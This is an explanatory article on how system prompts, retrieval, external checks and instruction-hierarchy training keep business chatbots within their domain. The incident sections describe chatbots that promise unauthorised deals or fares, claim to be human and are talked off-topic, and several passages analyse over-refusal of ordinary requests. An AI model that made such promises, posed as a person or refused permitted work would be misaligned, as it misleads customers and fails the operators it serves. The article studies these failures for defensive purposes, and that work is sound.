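# Prompting and retrieval as ways of steering language models, and whether they keep a model within its domain

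## Language models, prompts and retrieval

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs on very large bodies of writing. The finished model can summarise a contract, write code or chat about football, since each task involves producing a suitable continuation of the text it receives. Most businesses want something narrower, for example an assistant that answers only questions about their own products. They mainly use two methods to get it, prompt engineering and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Prompt engineering means choosing the wording, examples and order of the text that the model receives before it answers. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for each question and places what it finds beside the question, for the model to answer from.

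Both methods leave the model itself unchanged, which is much of their appeal. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (models that carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as search) for real users. Fourteen of the 20 used an off-the-shelf model with no further training. The teams said that further training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional network, so this share is only an indication of common practice.

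### From context to next word

Language models work on tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines a token as a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, usually at random but favouring the likely ones, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

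Two things determine these probabilities. One is the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers. The other is the weights, the numbers that training has set and that stay fixed while people use the model. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which C stands for the context and θ for the weights. For an answer of three tokens it comes to:

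P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | C, θ) = P(y₁ | C, θ) × P(y₂ | C, y₁, θ) × P(y₃ | C, y₁, y₂, θ)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model computes each token's probability from the context C, the weights θ and the tokens already written. Prompting and retrieval change C but not θ.

Suppose a model is answering a question about how long to hold down the reset button of a certain router, and has so far written "Hold the button for". Its training data contained plenty of router manuals and forum posts, so it might give "ten" a probability of 60% and "thirty" 20% (all figures here are invented). Adding a page from the right manual, which gives the time as fifteen seconds, to the context might raise the probability of "fifteen" to 95%. The weights are the same in both cases, and if the page is missing from the next request, "ten" is again the most likely next word.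 A model's stored knowledge is what it can say from its training alone. Retrieval does not delete that knowledge, so the manual page has to outweigh it.

Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where one message stops and the next begins, and developers train their models to treat messages differently depending on their source. But the model has no separate channel for rules. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data, and that the same email can be an instruction in one context and data in another.

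### The parts of a context

Suppose a company that makes home routers wants a support assistant for its website. The company is the operator, meaning that it builds the assistant on someone else's model and writes the standing instructions. When a customer sends a message, the company's software puts together a context with four main parts.

| Part of the context | Who supplies it | Content in the router example |
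|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Help customers with this company's routers; answer only from the manual passages supplied; decline other subjects; send refund requests to the staff |
| Retrieved passages | Search software, from the operator's documents | Two passages from the manual of the R4 router, one on its indicator lights and one on resetting it |
| Earlier turns | The customer and the assistant | The customer reported that the light on an R4 blinks orange; the assistant suggested a restart |
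| User message | The customer | The restart did not help, and the customer wants to know how to reset the router |

The system prompt comes first and stays the same from one customer to the next, but its name varies. OpenAI (2024) renamed its "system" messages "developer" messages in its specification of May 2024, and the 2025 version reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI adds itself. Others kept the old word, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that an operator's own prompt is still sometimes called a system prompt. The router maker's instructions are a system prompt whichever name is used.

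Such prompts can be a few lines long or run to many pages. In the survey that Pan and colleagues added to their interviews, 52% of the deployed agents had prompts of under 500 tokens, while a few had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the long ones belong mostly to assistants that, like the router maker's, face outside customers and need many restrictions. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and used a program to sort their text by function. About 58% of the words they could classify concerned tools and procedures, and about 5% concerned safety policy. Prompts for general chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and those for narrow or embedded assistants averaged 1,368. Most of the prompts are leaked or reconstructed texts that nobody can verify, and the program was right on only 35 of the 48 passages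 in a trial check, so the shares are rough, but they suggest that the prompts are more like operating manuals than statements of values.

Retrieved passages can enter the context in two ways. The simpler way is for the operator's software to run the search before the model starts and paste in the results. The other is to give the model search as a tool. OpenAI describes the steps: a message from the operator or OpenAI lists the available tools and how to call them; the assistant writes a message addressed to one of them; the tool's response joins the conversation as a new message; and the model runs again on the longer context. When the model searches this way, the manual passages come after the customer's question, so the order in the table is typical but not fixed. Contexts have become so varied that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for recording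 which messages appear, in what order and under what conditions. Many contexts also include parts that the router example leaves out, such as notes saved from a customer's previous visits.

The context includes earlier turns because the model has no other record of them. Its weights do not change during a conversation, so the software must supply the customer's first complaint again with every new message. Every model can take in only a limited number of tokens, and the router maker's rules, manuals and customer conversations must together fit within that limit. When a conversation in OpenAI's ChatGPT exceeds the limit, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, perhaps without the user's knowledge.

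The customer usually sees only their own messages and the replies. They may not know that a system prompt exists, and they may want something different from the conversation than the router maker does.

### Changing or reading the model itself

A company with access to a model's weights, or to a provider's training service, can change the model itself as well as its context. Describing changes to the model requires four terms.

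Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. The router maker could fine-tune a model on thousands of its past support conversations, and the change would then affect every answer, whatever the context contained.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it turns its context into probabilities. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay the same. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers of computation, each producing a list of 12,288 numbers for each token, so the layer outputs alone came to more than a million numbers per token.

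A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. An engineer might run a thousand router questions and a thousand unrelated ones through the model, save the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then flag a new request while the model is processing it, but it does not change the answer.

Activation steering alters a model's answer by changing its activations while it runs, without changing the context or the weights. For instance, an engineer can add a fixed list of numbers to the activations that was linked in earlier tests to refusing a request.

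Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed-source models, whose weights the provider does not release, so the context was the part most teams could work on directly.

### Where the two methods came from

Before 2020, people usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI had already tried describing the task in the model's input instead, but the results were poor. Its 2019 model GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

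In May 2020 Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They tested it in three ways: with an instruction only (zero-shot), with an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as the context could hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. The weights were identical in all three conditions, so the gain of about seven points came entirely from text in the context. On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 did badly even with examples. Its context also held only 2,048 tokens, fewer than many system prompts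 use today.

The first RAG paper appeared in the same month. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wanted a model whose knowledge people could inspect and update, which is hard to do when the knowledge is stored in the weights. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, built a search index over them, and gave the model the question together with the passages the search found. The model that wrote the answers had only 400 million weights, but the best version of the system got 44.5% of Natural Questions exactly right, against 36.6% for a model of 11 billion weights that answered from stored knowledge alone. Unlike the builders of most later RAG systems, Lewis and colleagues also fine-tuned the model and the part of the search that encodes the question. The router maker would more likely take a finished model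 and just add the passages.

In one of their smaller results, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered Natural Questions items correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy an answer from a passage, and for general question answering it is. But it also means that the model was not confined to its documents, which matters a good deal for an operator with a fixed set of manuals.

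System prompts became a standard part of the context as developers moved from models that continue any text to models fine-tuned on conversations in which each message is labelled with its source. According to Anthropic, most early uses outside everyday chat needed a prompt for a single task, such as classifying or generating text, but engineers who build agents now have to manage instructions, tools, outside data and message history over many turns.

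Today's assistants often run their own searches. Web search is one of 13 kinds of capability described in the prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected, and the prompts of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each describe 12 of the 13. Such an assistant can decide whether to search and what to search for, so when it searches the open web, the operator no longer knows in advance which texts will enter the context. However, Pan and colleagues found that agents for outside customers tend to have especially restricted workflows, with retrieval set up in advance to cover specific document stores.

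### Two questions for an operator

The router maker needs to know how much the wording of the system prompt affects the answers, and when the model will follow a manual page that contradicts its stored knowledge. It also needs to know whether the prompt and manuals are enough to keep the assistant within its domain, roughly the requests, sources and actions the company intends for it. Some customers will ask for help with a rival's router or a school essay, and someone may disguise the essay request as a router question. The assistant has to decline all of these and still help the customer whose orange light is blinking. If prompts and manuals are not reliable enough for this, the company needs an additional safeguard, such as a separate program that checks requests and answers, or a probe on the model's activations.

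## What it means to keep a model within a domain

The router maker wants its assistant to discuss only the company's routers, to answer only from the company's documents and to leave refunds to the staff. It probably also wants the assistant to be polite. An assistant can follow any one of these rules while breaking another, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

### Subject, source, role and authority

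The rules set four kinds of limit. A subject limit determines which requests the assistant answers, and a source limit determines where the content of its answers may come from. A role limit covers how the assistant presents itself, including its tone and whether it claims to be a person. An authority limit covers what it may do or promise on the company's behalf. Each invented answer below breaks exactly one of these limits.

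| Limit | The router maker's rule | An answer that breaks only this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discuss only our routers | A student wants help with an essay on the company's finances, and the assistant writes a polite, accurate summary of an annual report that the search found among the company's documents |
| Source | Answer only from our documents | The assistant gives ten seconds as the time to hold the reset button, from stored knowledge, although the manual gives fifteen |
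| Role | Be polite and never claim to be a person | The assistant correctly gives fifteen seconds, from the manual, and adds that it has the same router at home |
| Authority | Leave refunds to the staff | The assistant correctly describes the refund terms in the manual, then tells the customer that their refund is approved |

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why an operator might want a subject limit even for requests as harmless as the student's. Off-topic users run up computing costs, and an embarrassing answer can damage the company's reputation. A company may also have a legal duty to test its assistant before release, which is very hard if the assistant will discuss anything.

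A source limit concerns where an answer comes from, not whether it is true. The first RAG system gave some correct answers without a supporting passage, and under a strict source limit those answers would count as failures. An assistant that repeats a mistake from an outdated manual has kept to its sources but misinformed the customer.

Authority covers both actions and promises, which need different treatment. If the router maker never connects the assistant to its payment system, the assistant cannot pay a refund, however badly it follows its instructions. But a promise is only text, so any model that can discuss refunds can also promise one.

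*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned incorrect advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot while looking for a flight to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied well within the 90 days, but got no refund. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

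The chatbot's answer was on subject and its tone was fine, but it offered the customer something that the airline did not allow. It also contradicted the airline's page, so it broke a source limit if Air Canada had meant the chatbot to answer from that page. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. A language model may have made the rule up, or an employee may have typed it into a script years earlier. The case is still often told as a story about generative AI. Fast Company, for example, wrote in April 2026 that the chatbot had "fabricated" the discount.

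Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

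Tests of subject limits would not have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake. One such test, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), gave models a narrow purpose in the system prompt and checked which requests they declined. The paper separates an assistant's "policies", which set the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests, from its "response styles", such as politeness. Its sample policies also forbid processing transactions and impersonating staff, but the requests that the models should have declined were exam questions on general subjects, so the results are evidence only about subject limits. None of the 20 open-weight models scored above 80 out of 100 in English. The researchers argue that an assistant which answers a harmless off-topic question has lost control, and may therefore be prone to costly errors like Air Canada's. That may be so, but Air Canada is a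 poor example, because its chatbot could have declined every exam question in the test and still have given Moffatt the wrong rule.

The support chatbot of DPD, a parcel company in Britain, failed to keep to its role. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, a customer named Ashley Beauchamp got it to swear, call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and criticise the company in a haiku. Much of this was about DPD and parcel delivery, so a filter for off-topic requests might well have let it through.

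In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) and the BBC, DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and said it had immediately switched off the AI part of the chat. The statement gives no details of the update. If the update removed or damaged the chatbot's instructions, we can learn little from the episode about how well a model follows instructions that are in place.

A month before DPD's trouble, the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a visitor a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar. Selling Chevrolets was the chatbot's subject, so the only question was whether it had the authority to make that deal. The dealer did not honour it, according to CX Foundation (2026), a trade site for customer service. Air Canada had to pay partly because the tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's answer. Someone who had talked a chatbot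 into selling a car for one dollar would probably find it much harder to show that relying on its answer was reasonable.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Whether a prompt and a set of manuals are sufficient depends on what the operator asks of them. The router maker might want a tolerable error rate over its ordinary customers, or it might want a bound that holds for every possible input. Written out, with x for a request, r for the error rate the company can live with and ε for the bound:

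Error rate: the average of P(failure | x) over the requests that customers actually send ≤ r

Bound: P(failure | x) ≤ ε for every x that anyone could send

The first line weights requests by how common they are, so rare ones hardly count. In the second, a single bad request breaks the bound, even if nobody has sent it yet. Suppose, for example, that a school essay request disguised as a router question succeeds nine times out of ten, and that one customer in 100,000 sends it. It adds 0.0009% to the average error rate, which the company would never notice, but any true bound for that assistant must be at least 90%.

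Unlike a bound, an error rate can also go out of date, because it depends on the mix of requests. If a customer posts the wording of the disguised essay request online and thousands of people copy it, last month's error rate no longer applies. A bound would still hold, since it already covered that wording.

Ordinary testing can establish only the first kind of sufficiency. If a company tries n typical requests and sees no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. With 3,000 requests that comes to 0.1%, which might be good enough for a router helpline. Emde and colleagues consider a more demanding operator, who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, and they put the required bound at roughly one in a billion. To show such a rate by testing alone, the operator would need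 about three billion requests in a row without a failure, or more than nine years of traffic. Even then the result would hold only for requests like those in the test. A bound this low therefore has to come from a mathematical argument about the system, such as the certificate that Emde and colleagues propose, which limits the probability of each unwanted answer separately.

The legal standard in the Air Canada case was closer to the first meaning. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken "reasonable care" to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and found that it had not. It did not require the airline to guarantee that no customer would ever get a wrong answer. This was a single small-claims decision, and a regulator of medical or financial advice might well require a stricter standard.

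Both definitions have a gap as they stand: an assistant that declines every request never leaves its domain, so it meets any error rate and any bound. To rule this out, an operator also has to count false refusals, the router questions that the assistant wrongly declines. Lei and colleagues build this into their definition of "operational safety", which they measure with the harmonic mean of two percentages:

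score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of in-domain requests that the assistant accepts, and R is the share of out-of-domain requests that it refuses. An assistant that refuses everything has an A of zero, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average of A and R would give it 50. An assistant that accepts everything also scores zero.

The formula treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but they seldom are for a particular operator. For example, a hypothetical lenient assistant might accept 99% of router questions and refuse 60% of everything else, while a strict one accepts 60% and refuses 99%. Both score about 75. If 950 of every 1,000 requests to the router maker are router questions, the lenient assistant wrongly refuses about 10 of them and answers 20 off-topic requests. The strict one wrongly refuses 380 and answers at most one off-topic request. Hardly any support department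 would choose the strict one, though a company whose off-topic answers could injure someone might. An operator therefore needs to know both percentages and the likely mix of requests.

A bound has the same drawback. Emde and colleagues use a threshold to decide whether the system releases or rejects an answer, and they note a possible trade-off between the strength of the guarantee and how accurately the system sorts requests. A stricter threshold gives a stronger guarantee but is likely to make the system reject more good answers as well.

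### Amazon's Rufus and the edge of a subject

Rufus was the shopping assistant in Amazon's app and website. Amazon says it was built on several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got it to answer requests unrelated to shopping, some of them potentially harmful. In one researcher's demonstration, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then answered an unrelated request that it should have declined. A measure that counted only improper answers would have missed the mistaken refusal.

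Rufus had drawn complaints about refusals before. An early review, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Unhelpful AI Shopping Assistant*, found that it answered direct questions about a product well but seemed too careful and restricted to help much with recommendations. An assistant can evidently be too strict with ordinary customers and too lax with determined ones at the same time. Tightening all its rules might make the first problem worse without solving the second.

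None of the reports gives a failure rate. For *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026), the writer tested Rufus himself. Rufus explained the differences between two families of computer processor at the first attempt. It began to answer a question about the AI investment boom and then broke off, and his other attempts failed. The reports show that Rufus had no working limit on its subject matter, but not how often it strayed with ordinary shoppers, because people mostly post their successes.

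A reader commented under the article that the processor question was a good one for a shopping assistant, since it compared two types of product. According to Popular Science's *How to use Rufus AI to shop smarter on Amazon*, shoppers could ask how two kinds of television technology compare, and their questions did not have to concern anything on sale at Amazon. If televisions are allowed, it is hard to see why processors should not be. Part of what looks like a failure may therefore be disagreement about where the domain ends, which an operator has to settle before counting errors of either kind. Lei and colleagues dealt with this problem in their own test by having three people classify each in-domain question and keeping only those on which all three agreed. This made the test cleaner but excluded borderline questions, which real customers also ask.

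Accounts also differ on how much such use costs. Fast Company, without giving figures, cites a report from the security company Lasso that it led to heavy processing costs. A law professor, also without giving figures, thought a similar case at the restaurant chain Chipotle did not meaningfully affect the company's costs.

The reports date from before 13 May 2026, when Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping". According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), shoppers had to click an icon to reach Rufus, whereas the new tool appears by default in the search bar. The reported failures may not occur in the new tool. Its users are also likely to be a different mix, so an error rate measured on Rufus would not apply to it.

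### Checks outside the model and monitoring inside it

When a prompt fails to keep a model within its limits, the operator can add a safeguard outside or inside the model. In an external check, something other than the answering model tests the request, the documents or the answer. The router maker could run a small program that separates router questions from other messages, or one that compares every number in an answer with the manual page. Internal monitoring means reading the model's activations while it runs, for example with a probe, to detect when it is straying from its domain or its sources.

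A safeguard counts as an external check if it does not use a model's activations. The certificate of Emde and colleagues is an external check by this definition. Their system compares the probability that the main model gives to an answer with the probability that a second model, trained only on in-domain text, gives to the same answer. The operator needs these probabilities as well as the finished text, but not the activations of either model.

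The failure of a prompt shows at most that the prompt was not enough, and there are simpler remedies to rule out before concluding that operators need to look inside the model. A program that compared the Air Canada chatbot's reply with the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction. A list of swear words would have stopped DPD's chatbot from swearing, though probably not from writing the haiku. Operators can often prevent unwanted actions, though not unwanted promises, by withholding the tool the model would need.

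The failure of one external check does not settle the matter either. Reddit users claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to keep Rufus on topic. A check on outgoing text might also have stopped the answer that broke off midway, or that might have been an ordinary fault. Even if the Reddit users were right, they had found a weakness only in keyword filters, and a program that judges the meaning of a request could do better.

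To show that internal monitoring is needed, someone would have to run both kinds of safeguard on the same requests, with the same number of false refusals, and find failures that only the internal one catches. Such a failure might occur when the assistant correctly gives fifteen seconds as the reset time but takes the figure from stored knowledge without using the manual page. A program that compares the answer with the manual would find nothing wrong, but the activations might differ from those behind an answer drawn from the manual. The router maker may have no reason to care in this case, since the customer got the right answer, but relying on stored knowledge could matter when it disagrees with the manual.

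Access also matters. An operator that uses a closed-source model cannot read its activations, but it can add an external check without anyone's permission.

### When the prompt may not be at fault

Viral stories of runaway chatbots are poor evidence about prompts until someone establishes what produced the text. In 2026, posts spread on LinkedIn and Instagram claiming that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug computer code for free. According to Fast Company, an unnamed source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this, and that the company believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. This account relies on the company's own inquiry, but the posts that Fast Company saw all used the same image as proof. If many people had tried it themselves, they would probably have posted different images.

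The Chipotle story is harder to judge. In March 2026 a similar post claimed that Pepper, the restaurant chain's ordering chatbot, could write software. A Chipotle spokeswoman told the trade publication CIO that the post was "Photoshopped", and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. If she was right, there was no language model and no prompt that could have failed. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from June 2026, reports as fact that Pepper answered coding questions. It says that two developers connected Pepper to programming tools, and that Chipotle then changed its product to prevent this. CX Foundation had already written in March that Chipotle had "rectified the issue", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the post was forged.

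Gizmodo describes Pepper as running on Amelia, a conversation system that it contrasts with the newer chatbots built on ChatGPT, but does not explain how such a system could have written new code. Chipotle may have added a language model without its spokeswoman knowing, or the developers may have reached some other system. Chipotle has since changed the product, so outsiders can no longer check. The case remains disputed, and neither a failure nor a hoax has been proven.

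In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its telephone assistant, Olive, had talked about its mother. One user gave a date of birth and heard that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Another wrote on X that Olive kept claiming to be a real person. The behaviour was real, but a prompt probably did not cause it. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, it reportedly followed an upgrade based on Google's Gemini models, which suggests that a new model had started inventing a family for Olive.

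RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports Woolworths' explanation that an employee had written a number of responses about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had removed them after complaints. Olive dates from 2018, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, so scripts of that age are plausible. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) suggests that something that looked like a date of birth probably triggered a stock line from an old decision tree, a set of fixed if-then rules. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but it fits the report of the customer who had just given a date of birth.

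On that account, Olive's talk about its mother followed what its operator had once written, even though customers hated the result. Rewording the system prompt would not have helped. A probe would probably have been useless too, because a script that runs outside the model leaves no trace in the model's activations. A check on outgoing messages could have caught the line if someone had thought to forbid the assistant from claiming relatives.

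The same article reports that Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items, a fault that drew less attention. When the writer asked what a particular product cost, Olive replied with stock levels and pickup fees. According to the article, a language model has no access to current prices unless the operator connects it to a live database, and a weak connection can produce outdated ones. Unlike the remarks about its mother, this was a source failure on the assistant's proper subject, and a customer on a tight budget could easily have missed it.

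## How a prompt changes what a model says

Olive's remarks about its mother probably came from a script, and Woolworths could stop them by deleting the script. An operator who edits a system prompt has less direct control, because each instruction only changes how likely different answers are, and so does everything the customer types.

### The same formula for operator and customer

Take the first message of a conversation, with no retrieved passages. The context then consists of the system prompt s and the user message u, and the model computes

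P(y | s, u)

which is the probability of an answer y given both texts. Statisticians call this conditioning on s and u.

Suppose a student asks the router maker's assistant for help with a school essay. With an empty system prompt, the model might help 97% of the time (the figures are invented). If the system prompt tells it to answer only questions about the company's routers, that might fall to 10%. If the student then adds that the essay is about the R4 router, it might rise to 40%. The company's instruction made help less likely and the student's sentence made it more likely, but neither made it certain or impossible. In an ordinary program, the company could write a rule that no customer message can change, but a customer's message can weaken an instruction in a system prompt.

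### The context as evidence

The best-known explanation of how a context has this effect treats it as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assumed that a hidden "concept" shapes every document in the training data. Biographies on Wikipedia, for instance, tend to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model that has learned this can read that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, infer the pattern, and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". For a finite list of concepts, their formula is:

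P(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last term follows Bayes' rule. After each new sentence, the odds between two concepts change by a factor that depends on how well each concept predicts the sentence:

new odds = old odds × P(sentence | concept 1) / P(sentence | concept 2)

This invented example has two concepts, "support bot" and "general assistant". Before the model reads the system prompt, its odds for the support bot are 1 to 9. The system prompt has four sentences, each three times as likely in a support bot's context as in a general assistant's. A support bot declines 95% of essay requests, and a general assistant declines 5%.

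| Sentences read | Odds, support bot to general assistant | Probability of "support bot" | Probability of declining the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 86% |

If a customer writes four sentences that each favour the general assistant by a factor of 3, the odds return to 1 to 9 and the assistant again declines only 14% of essay requests. The router maker could write eight sentences and raise the odds to 729 to 1, but eight such sentences from the customer would bring them back to 1 to 9. A theorem about the limits of any prompt rests on similar reasoning.

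Xie and colleagues proved their result for prompts made of n worked examples followed by a new case. The examples multiply the weight of each wrong concept, relative to the correct one, by exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the router example r is −ln 3, or about −1.1 per sentence, so four sentences shrink the relative weight of "general assistant" to 1/81 of what it was. As long as r stays below zero, further examples push the wrong concept's relative weight towards zero. This happens only if each example carries enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt itself, since real documents seldom jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

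The proof also assumes that the training documents come from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and produce a token at each step. It further assumes that the language model has learned their statistics perfectly and that the training data include the correct concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper, points out that the result is not a theorem about natural-language prompts in general, so the router example only illustrates the idea.

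### Tests of the Bayesian account

Some later experiments fit the account well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested it on models fine-tuned to follow instructions, mainly an 8-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama family. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no as someone with an unusual personality would, such as a person who believes life has no meaning. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in keeping with that personality. As they added examples, the probability changed little at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off.

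The router example has the same S-shape. Of its four sentences, the first and last each raise the probability of "support bot" by 15 points, and the middle two raise it by 25 each. But in the experiments, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of the number of sentences, for example, the router maker would need 16 sentences rather than four to move the odds from 1:9 to 9:1.

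Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to part of the data and predicted the rest, with an average correlation of 0.98 between prediction and measurement. The held-out cases differed from the fitted ones in how strongly the researchers had also steered the model's activations. The formula therefore describes these curves well, but the result is weaker evidence that anyone could predict what a new system prompt will do.

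In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for Bayesian beliefs inside six open models by giving them data from 40 hidden Markov models. For such data, one can calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each token. Probes recovered these beliefs from the activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers intervened on the part of the activations that the probes had identified, the models' predictions stayed about as good as without intervention, while control interventions made them much worse. The models therefore seem to both contain and use this information, at least for artificial data of this kind.

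The evidence against the account is also substantial. In true Bayesian updating, the order of independent pieces of evidence makes no difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, list earlier studies in which language models broke this rule or weighted evidence by its position in the context. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a related argument that a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it reads more data of the same kind, but language models' predictions do. It also describes a rival account, in which a model reading examples behaves as if it were fitting a formula to them in small steps (gradient descent). Some small trained models closely match this behavior.

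Filbry and colleagues tested models by asking them to state probabilities and revise them as evidence came in. One test used an invented world of proteins, for which the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The models generally violated Bayes' rule unless they first wrote out their reasoning. When they could also run code, they came close to correct answers even on problems with no exact solution. But a model that is bad at stating probabilities could still weigh its context in a roughly Bayesian way when it continues a text, which is a different task.

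A more basic problem with applying Xie and colleagues' theory to deployed models is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue documents. Developers then train the model further on conversations with labelled messages, and the same sentence can have very different effects depending on its label. Researchers could make the arithmetic fit by giving a sentence a factor of, say, 30 in the system prompt and 1.2 when it comes from a customer, but if they choose the factors only after seeing the result, the theory no longer predicts anything. For a deployed assistant, the theory is therefore more useful for explaining why contrary text can weaken an instruction than for calculating how much text that takes.

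### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that language models often gave an operator's instructions no more priority than text from users or strangers. It proposed ranking the operator's system message highest, followed by the user's messages and then text that arrives through tools such as web search.

A lower-ranked instruction has to give way only if it conflicts with a higher one. The researchers use the example of an assistant that sells cars. A customer who asks it to speak Spanish has given an "aligned" instruction, which the model should follow. Telling it to become a gardening helper is "misaligned". So is asking it to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow, simply because the request has nothing to do with selling cars. By this definition, the student's essay request to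 the router assistant is also misaligned, although it is harmless.

Wallace and colleagues taught the model the ranking by generating training conversations with aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to do. The researchers treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

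The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these conversations and compared it with a version trained the same way but without them. Resistance to attempts to override the operator improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attempt left out of the training. The model still followed harmless user instructions almost as often as the comparison version. It did worse on two sets of requests designed to provoke mistakes: harmless questions about the system prompt, and permitted requests that looked like attacks.

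The researchers also tried just writing the ranking into the system prompt. Training worked far better, although combining the two sometimes gave the best result. The comparison is useful to operators, who can usually change only the prompt. Telling the model to put the company's instructions first adds another sentence to the context, whereas training changes the weights and therefore how the model responds to everything in the system message.

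A trained model still computes P(y | s, u) from one sequence of tokens, and a high rank makes an instruction more influential but not binding. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

Their model is long out of date, but the approach is now normal. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers train models to put higher-ranked instructions first. OpenAI's specification now separates the company's own messages from the operator's, which suggests at least one more rank than the original three. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published method for more than three or four ranks and proposed one for five. Outsiders therefore know the intended order better than they know how laboratories train models to follow its finer distinctions.

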